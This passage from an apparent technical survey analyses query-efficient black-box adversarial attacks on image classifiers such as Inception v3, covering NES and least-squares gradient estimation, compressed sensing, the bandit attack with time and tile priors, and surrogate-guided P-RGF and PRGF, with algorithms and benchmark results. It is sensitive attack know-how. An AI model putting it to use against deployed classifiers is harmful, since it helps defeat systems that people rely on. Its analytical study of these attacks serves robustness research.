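With 50 directions on Inception v3, NES and least squares differ by about 0.02%, so switching to least squares would not noticeably improve an attack. Two random directions in 268,203 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.002, and overlaps this small matter only when there are very many of them. When the number of directions k reaches the dimension d, least squares recovers the gradient exactly, while the overlaps add an error to the NES estimate as large as the gradient itself.

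### Two optimality theorems

After linking NES to least squares, Ilyas and colleagues give two theorems on the optimality of least squares. According to Theorem 2, if y equals Ag plus independent normal errors of equal variance, then least squares is the minimum-variance unbiased estimator of g. An estimator is unbiased if its average over the errors equals g, for every possible g.

The proof uses the Cramér–Rao inequality, under which no unbiased estimator can have a covariance smaller than the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. That matrix measures how sharply nearby values of the unknown can be distinguished from the data. Here it equals AᵀA divided by the noise variance, a d × d matrix of rank at most k, so it has an inverse only if k ≥ d. The proof's formula for least squares contains the inverse of AAᵀ, which exists only if k ≤ d. Both conditions hold only when k = d. Ilyas and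 colleagues do apply the result to that case in their main text, but the theorem is stated without the restriction.

With fewer than d measurements, no unbiased estimator exists. The part of g perpendicular to the measured directions has no effect on y, so no function of y can equal it on average. Even at k = d, unbiasedness is not obviously desirable. In the example above, an error of 0.5 in the second measurement shifts the least-squares estimate by 0.83. If the second direction were (0.995, 0.1, 0), almost parallel to the first, the same error would shift it by 5. Among d random directions in d dimensions, at least one is usually close to a linear combination of the others, so small errors in y can cause large errors in the estimate.

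Theorem 3 states that when k is far below d, as it is for attackers, minimum-norm least squares has the smallest variance, and hence the smallest error, of all estimators "with no empirical loss". For the proof, Ilyas and colleagues cite Meir's *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators* (1994). Meir studies how to fit a linear model to n examples, each an input vector of d entries with a noisy output. To apply his results to gradients, we treat each input as a direction, each output as a measured derivative, and the unknown weights as g.

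Meir assumes that the inputs and the unknown weights both follow normal distributions with no preferred direction, and lets n and d grow in a fixed ratio. Under these assumptions, of all the weight vectors that fit the examples exactly, the shortest has the smallest variance. They all have the same bias, so the shortest also has the smallest error. If the outputs are exact and the true relation is linear, that error is 1 − n/d times the error from guessing zero, which agrees with the alignment of k/d.

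Theorem 3 compares only estimates with "no empirical loss", meaning those that reproduce every measurement exactly. The NES estimate does not meet this condition. In the example, it implies a derivative of 6.84 along (1, 0, 0), where the measurement was 3. The theorem therefore does not show whether least squares is better than NES.

Meir shows that fitting noisy measurements exactly may not be worthwhile. He splits the measurements into K separate groups, applies least squares to each group and averages the results. When the measurements are few and noisy, this average has a smaller error than least squares on all of them together. For a linear relation, the best K is 1 plus the ratio of noise variance to signal variance, so if the noise has three times the variance of the signal, the best K is four. If the directions have length 1, putting each measurement in its own group produces the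 NES estimate, apart from its length. However, when k is far below d, nearly all of the improvement comes from averaging making the estimate shorter, which doesn't help an attacker because the attacker resets the length anyway.

### Why k measurements capture k/d of the gradient

In *Improving Gradient Estimation in Evolutionary Strategies With Past Descent Directions*, Meier, Mujika and colleagues (2019) prove a simpler result that doesn't require normal distributions or a limit. They wanted better gradient estimates for training neural networks without backpropagation. Their Proposition 1 states that the projection of g onto the span of the measured directions has the largest cosine with g of any vector in that span. Cheng and colleagues extended the proposition to any set of directions in their 2021 paper on convergence and applied it to adversarial attacks.

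Let Pg be the projection of g onto the span, and let v be any unit vector in the span. Since g − Pg is perpendicular to v, ⟨g, v⟩ = ⟨Pg, v⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖Pg‖, with equality when v points along Pg. Least squares returns Pg, so it is the best estimate in the span for every gradient and every choice of directions.

A vector outside the span could beat least squares by luck, but its expected cosine with the gradient is lower unless the attacker has some reason to expect one sign more than the other in the unmeasured part. Suppose the attacker has measured the 3 and the 4 in the earlier example, and the third entry of the gradient is equally likely to be 12 or −12. Guessing (3, 4, 1) gives a cosine of 0.56 if the entry is 12 and 0.20 if it is −12. The average is 0.377, slightly below the 0.385 that least squares gives in both cases.

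To extend this to every procedure, suppose that g is equally likely to point in any direction and that the attacker measures perpendicular directions one after another. (Measuring within the span of earlier directions would reveal nothing new.) The first direction captures on average 1/d of g's squared length. The remainder is equally likely to point anywhere in the other d − 1 dimensions, so the second direction captures on average 1/(d − 1) of the remaining squared length. That remaining squared length averages (d − 1)/d of the original, so the second direction also adds 1/d. Each further measurement adds the same amount, so k measurements capture k/d on average.

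The same calculation holds if the attacker chooses each direction after seeing all the previous answers, because those answers contain no information about the direction of the unmeasured part of g. Given the answers, that part contributes zero on average to the inner product of g with any vector the attacker might return. The best vector to return is therefore Pg scaled to length 1, and its expected cosine with g is at most √(k/d), which is 0.0137 for 50 measurements on Inception v3.

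(Alignment is slightly more lenient than the inner product because squaring removes the sign. A procedure could raise its expected alignment a little above k/d by returning an unmeasured direction whenever the measured derivatives turned out unusually small. It would not know whether that direction led up or down, so the attack would gain nothing.)

With k random perpendicular directions, the expected alignment is k/d for every gradient. As Meier and colleagues point out, the number of measurements needed is therefore the target alignment times d. On Inception v3, a cosine of 0.1 (an alignment of 0.01) takes about 2,700 measurements, and an alignment of one half takes about 134,000.

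### What the bound assumes

The argument for k/d depends on four conditions.

- The loss is linear over the distance of a finite difference. Curvature and kinks introduce errors into y, and least squares magnifies them whenever the directions nearly coincide.
- The measurements are exact. If they have independent errors of equal variance, and the gradient is normal with no preferred direction, the best estimate is Aᵀ(AAᵀ + rI)⁻¹y, where I is the identity matrix and r is the noise variance divided by the variance of a gradient entry. With r = 0 this is least squares. As r grows, its direction approaches that of Aᵀy, so NES is the best estimator when noise overwhelms the signal.
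- The attacker has no reason to expect the gradient to point in one direction more than another.
- The attacker estimates the gradient at one image and starts from nothing at the next. In an actual attack, successive gradients are usually similar.

The problem's definition also favours l2 attacks, because it measures the length of ĝ in l2. An l-infinity attacker steps along sign(ĝ), and two estimates with the same alignment can differ greatly in how much such a step raises the loss. Measuring 50 single coordinates or 50 random directions gives the same expected alignment, 50/268,203. But the coordinates give only 50 signs, so a sign step based on them gains on average about 0.02% of the largest possible rise in the loss. If the gradient's entries are roughly normal, the random directions give an estimate that is weakly correlated with the gradient in every coordinate, and a sign step gains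 a share equal to the cosine between the two, about 1.4%. That is some 70 times more from the same number of measurements, although the two choices are almost equally good by the criterion of the gradient estimation problem.

### When some directions are likelier than others

Ilyas and colleagues consider the third condition the weak one, because gradients of image classifiers have structure that an attacker can predict. Bayesian statistics provides a way to calculate how much such knowledge helps.

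Suppose that, before any queries, the attacker's beliefs about g are a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. After observing y, the vector of length 1 with the largest expected inner product with g points along the posterior mean, the average of g over everything still possible. For exact measurements the posterior mean is

ΣAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹y

If Σ is a multiple of the identity, it cancels and leaves the least-squares formula. Least squares is therefore the best Bayesian estimate for an attacker whose prior treats all directions as equally likely. An l-infinity attacker, who moves each coordinate by a fixed amount, gains most on average by following the signs of the same posterior mean.

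Suppose g has two entries with prior variances 9 and 1, and the attacker measures a derivative of 5 along (1, 1). Least squares divides this equally and returns (2.5, 2.5). The posterior mean is (4.5, 0.5), because the first entry is more likely to account for most of the total. Both vectors agree with the measurement, but the posterior mean lies outside the span of (1, 1). The proposition about projections still holds, but the best estimate in the span is no longer the best overall.

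Prior knowledge also changes the best query. Averaged over the prior, a unit step along the least-squares direction has an inner product of 1.78 with the gradient. A unit step along the posterior mean, computed from the same measurement, raises this to 2.28. Measuring only the first coordinate instead raises it to 2.39. In general, the k best directions to measure are the k eigenvectors of Σ with the largest variances. They capture a share of the gradient's expected squared length equal to the sum of their variances divided by the sum of all d variances. This share is k/d only when all the variances are equal.

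Even moderately unequal variances can greatly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Suppose a tenth of the dimensions, known in advance, hold half of the gradient's expected squared length. Then k random directions within them have an expected alignment of 5k/d, so the attacker needs a fifth as many queries for the same expected alignment. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar derivatives, which gives attackers a prior of this kind. The gradient from the previous step and the gradient of a surrogate model are more specific, since each gives a single promising direction.

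An attacker can also use a prior by keeping the NES formula but drawing the random directions from an uneven distribution. *Guided evolutionary strategies* (2018) stretches the distribution along directions already believed to be close to the gradient. If the directions have covariance C, the expected estimate is Cg instead of g, so it exaggerates the favoured directions. The general formula of Cheng, Dong and colleagues shows when this helps. With a single query, the expected alignment is the mean squared cosine between the random direction and g, so favouring promising directions only helps. As k grows, the estimate converges to the direction of Cg, and further queries stop improving it. Least squares with the same directions does not have this limit, because each new independent direction enlarges the span, and the estimate reaches g once the directions span the whole space.

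### Sparse gradients and compressed sensing

A normal prior cannot represent the belief that a few unknown entries of the gradient are large and the rest are negligible. Compressed sensing, a field of signal processing, relies on this kind of sparsity. If at most s entries of g are non-zero, roughly s·log(d/s) random measurements are enough to recover all of g. With s = 1,000 on Inception v3, that would be around 5,600 measurements, up to a constant factor. Least squares would reach an alignment of only 0.02 with the same number of measurements.

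Suppose the gradient g is (0, 5, 0), and measuring it along (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 3) gives 5 and 10. Least squares returns the shortest vector that fits these results, (1.67, 1.67, 1.67), whose cosine with g is 0.58. An attacker who knows that only one entry is non-zero can recover all three entries exactly from the same two measurements. The second result is twice the first, and only the second coordinate has weights in that ratio, so the gradient must be (0, 5, 0).

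Ilyas and colleagues considered this approach but rejected it because they found no significant sparsity in the gradients. They computed the true gradients of Inception v3 for 5,000 random ImageNet images and measured how much of each gradient's squared length the largest k coefficients hold in the pixel basis, a wavelet basis (which separates an image into patterns of different sizes and positions) and a basis from principal component analysis. They acknowledge that the gradients might still be sparse in some other basis.

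Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2020), in *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)*, reached a more optimistic conclusion under a weaker condition than sparsity. They call a gradient compressible if its i-th largest entry is at most ‖g‖/i^(1/p) for some p between 0 and 1, which allows every entry to be non-zero. ZORO measures forward differences along about s·log(d/s) random vectors of +1 and −1, then uses the compressed-sensing algorithm CoSaMP to look for the vector with at most s non-zero entries that best fits the measurements. For smooth convex functions with compressible gradients and suitably small second derivatives, they prove that the total number of queries grows with the logarithm of d, down to an accuracy limited by noise.

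As evidence that real gradients are compressible, Cai and colleagues plotted the sorted gradient entries at 100 random points of an ImageNet attack, restricted to a random subspace of 1,000 dimensions. The entries fall off quickly, but sorted entries fall off for any vector. If they followed a normal distribution, the largest fifth would hold about 65% of the squared length, ‖g‖². The formal condition is much stricter, because with p below 1 the largest 100 entries must hold at least 99% of ‖g‖², however large d is.

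Those 100 entries are a tenth of the total in 1,000 dimensions, but they would be only one in 2,700 entries of a full Inception v3 gradient. That degree of sparsity is hard to reconcile with Ilyas and colleagues' finding that gradients are not sparse in the pixel basis. The plots are therefore better evidence for sparse recovery within small subspaces than for a logarithmic query count on full-sized images.

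Cai and colleagues also observed that gradients become less compressible as the optimisation approaches its goal. They built a variant, AdaZORO, which adjusts s during the run and switches to ordinary linear interpolation when the gradient is not compressible. On a full-sized image, that interpolation takes about d queries per gradient.

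## The bandit formulation and its two priors

The k/d bound assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance and starts from scratch on each image. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues dropped both assumptions by borrowing a method from online learning, in which a player keeps improving a single estimate as the target changes.

### Bandit convex optimisation

In *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2005) give the example of a company that decides every week how much to spend on each of d advertising channels. At the end of the week, it learns its total profit, but not what profit a different budget would have produced.

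Formally, the game has n rounds, a convex set S of allowed actions, and convex cost functions c₁, …, c_n with values between −C and C. In round t the player picks a point z_t in S and learns the number c_t(z_t). The expected regret is

E[Σ c_t(z_t)] − min over z in S of Σ c_t(z)

The losses may differ arbitrarily from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before the game starts. The player has infinitely many actions, so it cannot try each one, as a commuter choosing between three roads could. Instead, it relies on convexity to relate the loss from one action to the losses from others.

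Suppose for a moment that the player also learns the gradient of each cost. Zinkevich had already shown that ordinary gradient descent then has low regret, and the proof is short. Let z* be the best fixed action. Because the costs are convex,

c_t(z_t) − c_t(z*) ≤ ⟨∇c_t(z_t), z_t − z*⟩

A gradient step of size η changes the squared distance to z* by at most

−2η⟨∇c_t(z_t), z_t − z*⟩ + η²G²

where G is the greatest length a gradient can have. A round with high regret therefore brings the player closer to z*, and this cannot go on for long because a distance cannot fall below zero. If the player starts within a distance R of z*, adding up the rounds bounds the regret by R²/2η + nηG²/2. The best η makes this RG√n.

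Flaxman and colleagues noticed that the proof also works with a random vector whose average is the gradient. They build one from a single cost value. The player draws a direction u of length 1, plays z_t + δu instead of z_t, and uses

(d/δ)·c_t(z_t + δu)·u

The average of this vector is the gradient of c_t smoothed over a ball of radius δ. This is the Gaussian smoothing identity with a sphere in place of the normal distribution. Passing such estimates to an algorithm designed for true gradients is called a reduction from bandit feedback to full information, which Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) covers in part of a chapter.

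The estimate can be as long as dC/δ, so a small δ makes the steps erratic, while a large δ smooths away detail and makes the player act far from z_t. With the best compromise, Flaxman and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than n^(3/4) if the slopes of the costs have a known limit, and no faster than n^(5/6) if they don't. To cut the bound on regret per round tenfold, a player who sees gradients needs 100 times as many rounds. A player who sees only single values needs 10,000 times as many if the slopes have a known limit, and a million times as many if they don't.

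### From the game to the attack

In the attack, an action is a guess v at the direction of g, the gradient of the loss f at the current image. Ilyas and colleagues define its cost as

ℓ(v) = −⟨g, v/‖v‖⟩

This cost changes from round to round because the image changes, which changes g. Between rounds the attacker keeps a latent vector v, which is both the current guess and the record of past measurements. In an l2 attack v can be any vector, while in an l-infinity attack each of its entries stays between −1 and 1.

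The attack consists of three algorithms. As in earlier sections, h is the finite-difference distance and η is the step size for the image. The learning rate of v is λ, and δ controls how far the attacker explores around v.

Algorithm 1 refines the guess at a fixed image:

1. Choose a starting vector v.
2. In each round, play v as the guess.
3. Use Algorithm 2 to estimate Δ, the gradient of the cost with respect to v.
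4. Combine v and Δ, by a rule that depends on the norm, to get the next v.
5. After the last round, return v scaled to the boundary of the allowed set.

Algorithm 2 produces Δ:

1. Draw u with independent normal entries of variance 1/d, which gives it a length close to 1.
2. Form two guesses on opposite sides of v, q₁ = v + δu and q₂ = v − δu.
3. Approximate the cost of q₁ by (f(x) − f(x + hq₁))/h, and the cost of q₂ in the same way.
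4. Subtract the second cost from the first, divide by δ and multiply by u.

In the subtraction f(x) cancels, so the estimate takes only two queries:

Δ = ((f(x + hq₂) − f(x + hq₁)) / δh)·u

Algorithm 3 is the complete l2 attack, which moves the image and the guess in turn:

1. Set v to zero and x to the original image.
2. Continue for as long as the model still returns the correct class.
3. Take the current v as the guess.
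4. Move the image a distance η along v/‖v‖.
5. Estimate Δ with Algorithm 2, at the image from before this move.
6. Replace v with v + λΔ.
7. When the class changes, return the image.

The image thus moves once every two queries, or every three if the attacker checks its class each time. The pseudocode as printed has two gaps, since v is zero in the first round and so has no direction, and no step keeps the image inside the ball of radius ε. Royal Bank of Canada's *bandits.py*, an implementation in the attack library AdverTorch, fixes both by updating v before it moves the image and by projecting the image back into the ball.

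For l-infinity, the attacker replaces the addition in step 6 with exponentiated gradients. The attacker first converts each entry of v into p = (v + 1)/2, which behaves like the probability that this entry of the gradient is positive. The update multiplies p by e^(λΔ) and 1 − p by e^(−λΔ), using the matching entry of Δ, then rescales the two to sum to 1 and sets v = 2p − 1. Starting from v = 0, an update with λΔ = 0.5 raises p from 0.5 to 0.73 and v to 0.46. A second equal update raises v to 0.76, and further ones move it closer to 1.

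### What the latent vector remembers

The name "exploration" suggests that the attacker tests small variations of the current guess and keeps whatever improves it. But suppose the loss is linear over the distance of the probes. Then f(x + hq) = f(x) + h⟨g, q⟩, and

f(x + hq₂) − f(x + hq₁) = h⟨g, q₂ − q₁⟩ = −2hδ⟨g, u⟩

so that

Δ = −2⟨g, u⟩u

The guess v cancels, along with h and δ, leaving one mirrored pair of the NES estimator multiplied by a constant. The current guess therefore does not affect what the attacker measures next, and v is a running total of NES estimates, one direction per round.

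This is very close to momentum, in which an optimiser adds each new gradient to a fading sum of earlier ones, except that in the l2 attack the sum does not fade. If the gradient stayed constant, the NES formula would give v an alignment of t/(d + t + 1) after t rounds. On Inception v3, 1,000 queries would bring the cosine between v and the gradient to about 0.043. The NES attack in the same l2 experiments used 10 samples per step and discarded them after each step, which limits the cosine of each estimate to about 0.006.

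The l-infinity update also keeps a running total. Exponentiated gradients add 2λΔ to log(p/(1 − p)), so if v starts at zero, each entry is the hyperbolic tangent of the sum of its past λΔ values. The hyperbolic tangent preserves sign, and the image step uses only the signs of v, so on a linear loss exponentiated gradients move the image exactly as plain addition would.

When the loss is curved, v affects the measured slope because the two probes lie on either side of x + hv, so the attacker measures the slope there instead of at x. Nesterov's accelerated gradient method similarly takes the gradient a little ahead of the current position.

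The definition of the cost divides v by its length, but Algorithm 2 does not. The code in *bandits.py* scales q₁ and q₂ to length 1 before the queries. For small δ, this scaling shrinks the measured difference in proportion to 1/‖v‖ and removes the part of u that lies along v. A random u in 268,203 dimensions is almost perpendicular to v anyway, so the main effect is that new measurements have less influence as v grows.

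### The sign of the update

With the formulas as printed, the attack would lower the classification loss instead of raising it. Δ estimates the gradient of ℓ, which the attacker wants to reduce, but the update adds Δ to v. For example, if g = (3, −4), u = (1, 0) and λ = 0.1, then Δ = (−6, 0) and the first update gives v = (−0.6, 0). Moving the image along this v lowers the classification loss at a rate of 3 per unit distance and makes the model more confident of the correct class.

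The version that Ilyas and colleagues published at ICLR has the same sign error, as does the update for exponentiated gradients. Either subtracting λΔ or swapping the two loss values in Algorithm 2 would correct it. *bandits.py* swaps the values, multiplying u by f(x + hq₁) − f(x + hq₂) and adding the result. The error is almost certainly confined to the printed formulas, since an attack that lowered the loss could not have produced the reported success rates.

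### Gradients change slowly

A running total is useful only if old measurements remain relevant after the image has changed. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues ran NES attacks on 1,000 random ImageNet images and computed the true gradient at every step. The cosine similarity between successive gradients was typically about 0.9. They call this correlation the time-dependent prior. Successive gradients remained significantly correlated even at steps with an l2 length of 4.0, a typical size for the total change an attacker may make.

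An attacker has only a poor estimate of the previous gradient. If that estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.05 with the old gradient, it has a similarity of about 0.045 with the new one. The time prior therefore adds no new information, but it lets the attacker reuse most of the information gained from earlier queries.

The cosine of 0.9 between successive gradients does not by itself determine how long the savings last. If every step turned the gradient in a fresh random direction, the cosine between gradients ten steps apart would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and after 100 steps it would be practically zero. If v summed all the measurements without discounting old ones, most of them would be stale after 100 rounds, and v would be no better aligned with the gradient than a single new measurement. The bandit attack usually takes hundreds of rounds and still succeeds, so the gradients along its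 path must share a component that lasts much longer than this. The correlations at large step sizes also suggest such a component.

### Neighbouring pixels have similar derivatives

The data-dependent prior comes from the structure of images. Ilyas and colleagues divided the gradient for each of 5,000 ImageNet images into square tiles, replaced each entry with its tile's average in the same colour channel, and measured the cosine similarity between the result and the original gradient. The similarity fell as the tiles grew but stayed relatively high even for large tiles.

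The attack uses tiles of 6 × 6 pixels. Storing one number per tile and colour reduces the dimension 36-fold, from 268,203 to about 7,450. Whether this helps depends on c, the cosine between the tiled gradient and the true one. Averaging over tiles is a projection, so c² is the share of the gradient's squared length that survives it. Of that share, k random measurements among the tiled patterns capture on average k/(d/36). The expected alignment with the full gradient is therefore

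36c²·k/d

Without tiles it is k/d, so tiling helps if c is greater than 1/6. A gradient whose entries were independent random numbers would have a c of almost exactly 1/6, because a random vector has a 36th of its squared length in any subspace with a 36th of the dimensions. Tiling therefore helps whenever neighbouring derivatives tend to agree. With c = 0.5, for example, each query with tiles would be as useful as nine without them.

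Tiling caps the alignment at c², however many queries the attacker makes. With c = 0.5 the cap is 0.25. An attacker without tiles would need about 67,000 measurements to reach that level, so the cap hardly matters under a budget of 10,000 queries, though it would matter to someone who wanted a precise gradient.

This calculation assumes that the attacker also draws u from the tiled patterns. On a literal reading of a comment in Algorithm 3, the attacker instead draws u at full resolution and averages Δ over the tiles afterwards. Each measurement would then include noise from the slope along fine detail that the averaging removes, and the break-even value of c would rise from 1/6 to about 0.41.

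Earlier attackers had relied on the same regularity without calling it a prior, although Ilyas and colleagues describe priors as a previously unexplored aspect of the problem. The small patterns that ZOO enlarges by interpolation work for the same reason as tiles. The bandit attack adds a single vector v that can hold several kinds of prior knowledge at once. For instance, *bandits.py* lets the user supply a starting value for v, such as the gradient of a surrogate model. Other attacks use prior knowledge to decide where to change the image. Ntais and Avgerinos do this in *PriSM* with saliency maps, which mark the regions that most affect a model's output, and report 30–60% fewer queries than for uninformed attacks.

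### How much the priors help

The comparison of NES with the bandit attack on Inception v3 also covered l2 attacks and a bandit version that adds tiles to the time prior. Ilyas and colleagues used 10,000 random ImageNet images and chose the settings of every attack by grid search. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

| Norm | Attack | Mean queries, successes only | Failure rate | Mean queries on images NES solved | Mean queries if each failure counts as 10,000 |
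|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 1,735 | 3,570 |
| l-infinity | bandit, time prior | 1,781 | 11.6% | 1,214 | 2,730 |
| l-infinity | bandit, time prior and tiles | 1,117 | 4.6% | 703 | 1,530 |
| l2 | NES | 2,938 | 34.4% | 2,938 | 5,370 |
| l2 | bandit, time prior | 2,690 | 30.4% | 2,421 | 4,910 |
| l2 | bandit, time prior and tiles | 1,858 | 15.5% | 999 | 3,120 |

On images where NES succeeded, the full bandit attack needed 2.5 times fewer queries than NES for l-infinity and 2.9 times fewer for l2. Its failure rate was 4.8 times lower for l-infinity and 2.2 times lower for l2. The text of *Prior Convictions* gives larger factors, 5 for queries in l2 and 6 and 3 for failures, but the published results do not support them.

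The time prior alone nearly halved the failure rate for l-infinity but lowered it by only four percentage points for l2, where adding tiles then halved it. The time prior may help less for l2 because the perturbed image already contains information about past estimates. After many small l2 steps, the image's displacement from the original is roughly the sum of those estimates, so v partly duplicates information that NES also has. In the l-infinity attack, repeated clipping to the edge of the ball erases some of that information.

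The experiment does not show how much of the gain depends on the bandit method. It reports no result for NES with tiles, although Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry's code repository, *blackbox bandits* (2018), lists separate options for NES and for tiling. The original NES attack also used momentum, which carries gradient information from one step to the next, much as v does. The only settings listed for this experiment's NES baseline are a learning rate and the number of samples per step, so it may have run without momentum.

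The bandit attack also updates the image more often than NES. In an l-infinity attack, NES takes 100 samples per step and makes at most 100 updates, while the bandit attack updates after every two queries and makes about 5,000. The grid search selected 100 samples for NES, so NES presumably did worse with fewer. Updating after every two queries may be practical only for an attack that reuses information from earlier measurements.

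Ilyas and colleagues also tested two other networks, reusing the settings they had tuned for Inception v3. Against ResNet-50, the full bandit attack failed less often than NES in both norms, though only slightly for l2 (9.7% against 10.1%). Against VGG16 with the l2 norm, it failed on 17.2% of images, compared with 11.6% for NES. This contradicts the paper's statement that its best method consistently outperforms NES. When the bandit attack succeeded on VGG16, it used fewer queries, averaging 594 compared with 1,244 for NES. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the two attacks average about the same number, 2,210 for the bandit attack and 2,260 for NES.

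For VGG16, the comparison on images that NES solved must include some on which the bandit attack failed, probably counted at the full query budget. The bandit attack's mean in this comparison is 1,219 queries, about twice its mean of 594 over all its successes. The failure rates imply that at least 71% of the images were solved by both attacks, and a set that large could not average 1,219 queries if all the bandit attack's successes averaged 594.

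The team also found more direct evidence for the mechanism by tracking the cosine between each attack's estimate and the true gradient on 100 images. The bandit estimates had higher cosines than those of NES in both norms. Zheng and colleagues include the bandit attack among the seven score-based attacks in BlackboxBench.

### What the theory of bandits does not cover

Ilyas and colleagues take their algorithm from bandit optimisation but prove no regret bound for the attack. The theorems of Flaxman and colleagues do not apply, because the attack violates their assumptions.

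The cost ℓ is not convex. If g = (1, 0), then ℓ is −1 at the guess (1, 0) and 1 at the guess (−3, 0). At their midpoint, (−1, 0), ℓ is also 1, but a convex function could be at most 0 there, the average of the two values. Without the division by ‖v‖, the cost would be linear and therefore convex. But v can have any length in the l2 attack, so a longer guess in the right direction would always have a lower cost, and there would be no best fixed action to measure regret against.

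The losses are not fixed in advance either, because each guess moves the image and the new image determines the next gradient. Flaxman and colleagues restrict their results to sequences that do not react to the player, and say it is unclear whether their analysis extends to an opponent who does. Recent work on related problems includes *Direct Search Methods for Online Nonconvex Optimization Under Inexact Bandit Feedback* (2026) and *Bandit Convex Optimization with Gradient Prediction Adaptivity* (2026).

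Even where the theory applies, it gives little information about attacks of realistic length. Suppose the gradient g never changes, the cost is linear and v has length at most 1. With two queries per round, the attacker can form the estimate d⟨g, u⟩u for a random u of length 1. The estimate's squared length averages d‖g‖², so Zinkevich's argument bounds the regret by √(dn)·‖g‖ after n rounds. An attacker who always plays v = 0 and learns nothing has a regret of n‖g‖. The bound is lower than this only when n is greater than d, which requires more than 268,203 rounds on Inception v3, or about 7,450 with tiles. A budget of 10,000 queries allows only 5,000 rounds.

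Regret is also a poor measure of whether an attack succeeds. If the gradient alternated between (1, 0) and (−1, 0), every fixed guess would gain nothing in total, so an attacker who made no progress would have zero regret. Regret can also be high when an attack succeeds. An attacker whose guesses always have a cosine of 0.05 with a constant gradient gains a twentieth of what the best guess would, and so has 95% of the regret of an attacker who learns nothing. NES changes the label of most images with estimates that have an even lower cosine.

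## Priors from surrogate models and earlier queries

The bandit attack usually starts with no information about the gradient and builds an estimate from queries. An attacker with a surrogate model can start with the surrogate's gradient as a guess, since backpropagation gives it in full at any image without querying the target. The vector p denotes this gradient scaled to length 1. A transfer attack follows p without checking it against the target, while a prior-guided attack uses queries to measure how well p fits the target's gradient g and to find some of what p misses.

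Let the alignment D be the squared cosine of the angle between the prior direction p and the gradient g. Even a small D is very useful in high dimensions. ResNet-50 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, so the input dimension d is 150,528, and a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.0026 with the gradient. If p has a cosine of 0.1, then D is 0.01. An attacker without a prior would need about 1,500 random measurements to match that alignment.

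### Tilting the random directions

In 2019, Cheng and colleagues used the surrogate to decide where to query. Their attack, P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free), still adds up directions weighted by their measured slopes, as NES does, but it tilts every random direction towards p:

u = √w·p + √(1 − w)·r

Here r is a fresh random unit vector perpendicular to p, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. When w = 1/d, the directions tilt toward p no more than random directions do on average, and when w = 1, every direction is p itself.

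The best weight follows from the general alignment formula in the same paper. It depends on D, the number of queries k and the dimension d:

- w = 0 if D ≤ 1/(d + 2k − 2)
- w = 1 if D ≥ (2k − 1)/(d + 2k − 2)
- otherwise, w = (1 − D)(D(d + 2k − 2) − 1) / (2Ddk − D²d(d + 2k − 2) − 1)

For 50 queries on ResNet-50, the two limits correspond to cosines of about 0.0026 and 0.026. Below 0.0026, a random direction would do at least as well as the prior, so the attack samples only perpendicular to p. Above 0.026, p alone is better than any tilted sample, so the attack returns p without making the 50 queries. Between the limits, w rises with D. It falls as k grows because more queries make the random part more informative.

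The attacker has to estimate D. One finite difference along p gives ⟨g, p⟩, so only the length of g is still unknown. The squared slope along a random unit direction averages ‖g‖²/d, so the attacker can estimate ‖g‖² by measuring a few such slopes, averaging their squares and multiplying by d. Cheng and colleagues used ten slopes, which gives a typical error of about 22% in the length, and repeated the measurement every ten steps.

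They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with an l2 limit, a budget of 10,000 queries and 50 queries per estimate. The surrogate was ResNet-152. The table gives the success rate of each untargeted attack and the mean number of queries it used when it succeeded.

| Attack | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 95.5%, 1,718 | 98.7%, 1,081 | 98.4%, 969 |
| Bandit, time prior and tiles | 97.2%, 874 | 94.9%, 278 | 96.8%, 512 |
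| Uniform random directions | 97.7%, 1,309 | 99.8%, 935 | 99.5%, 809 |
| P-RGF | 98.1%, 745 | 99.8%, 521 | 99.6%, 452 |
| Uniform random directions, tiles | 99.1%, 910 | 100.0%, 464 | 99.8%, 521 |
| P-RGF, tiles | 99.1%, 649 | 99.7%, 370 | 99.6%, 352 |

Without tiles, the surrogate saved 43–44% of the queries on all three networks, even though ResNet-50 is closely related to the surrogate and VGG-16 is not. With tiles, the surrogate saved 20–32%. The surrogate and the tiles both reflect the smoothness of image gradients, which may be why their savings overlap. On VGG-16, the bandit attack had the lowest mean but failed on 5.1% of images. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the bandit attack averages about 770 queries, compared with 400 for P-RGF with tiles.

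With w fixed at 0.5, the attack relied too heavily on the surrogate. It needed 1,075 queries on VGG-16 and 990 on ResNet-50, more than with uniform directions, which ignore the surrogate. The best weight also changed during an attack. The surrogate's gradient was most useful in the first steps. Its cosine similarity to the true gradient then fell, and so did the calculated weight.

The surrogate helped more against some defences. P-RGF raised the success rate from 19.5% to 60.4% when the target resized and padded each image at random, but only from 50.3% to 51.4% against a learned denoiser. These tests used a smoothed version of the surrogate's gradient, which transfers better to defended models.

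### Measuring the prior directly

Two years later, Cheng and colleagues analysed a different estimator with almost the same name, PRGF. The attacker measures the slope along p itself and along k random directions perpendicular to p and to each other. The estimate is the projection of g onto the span of all k + 1 directions, which is the best estimate within that span. Its expected alignment is

D + (k/(d − 1))·(1 − D)

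The measurement along p captures a share D of the gradient's squared length. The remaining share, 1 − D, lies in the d − 1 dimensions perpendicular to p, and k random directions capture k/(d − 1) of it on average.

With d = 150,528, k = 50 and a prior whose cosine with the gradient is 0.1, the expected alignment is 0.01 + (50/150,527)·0.99, or about 0.0103. Using all 51 queries on random directions gives 51/150,528, or about 0.00034, which is about 30 times smaller. If the prior is perpendicular to the gradient, the attacker has wasted one query out of 51. Querying the prior improves the expected alignment whenever its squared cosine D is greater than 1/d. The prior can even point away from the gradient, because the measured slope is then negative and the projection reverses it.

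PRGF combines the two sources of information better than P-RGF does. Each slope that P-RGF measures mixes the slopes along p and r, and its weighted sum doesn't separate them. Suppose the prior has a cosine of 0.02, so D is 0.0004. With 50 queries, P-RGF's best weight is about 0.025, and the formula gives an alignment of 0.00047, little more than p achieves alone. PRGF with p and 49 random directions reaches 0.00073 because the two contributions add up.

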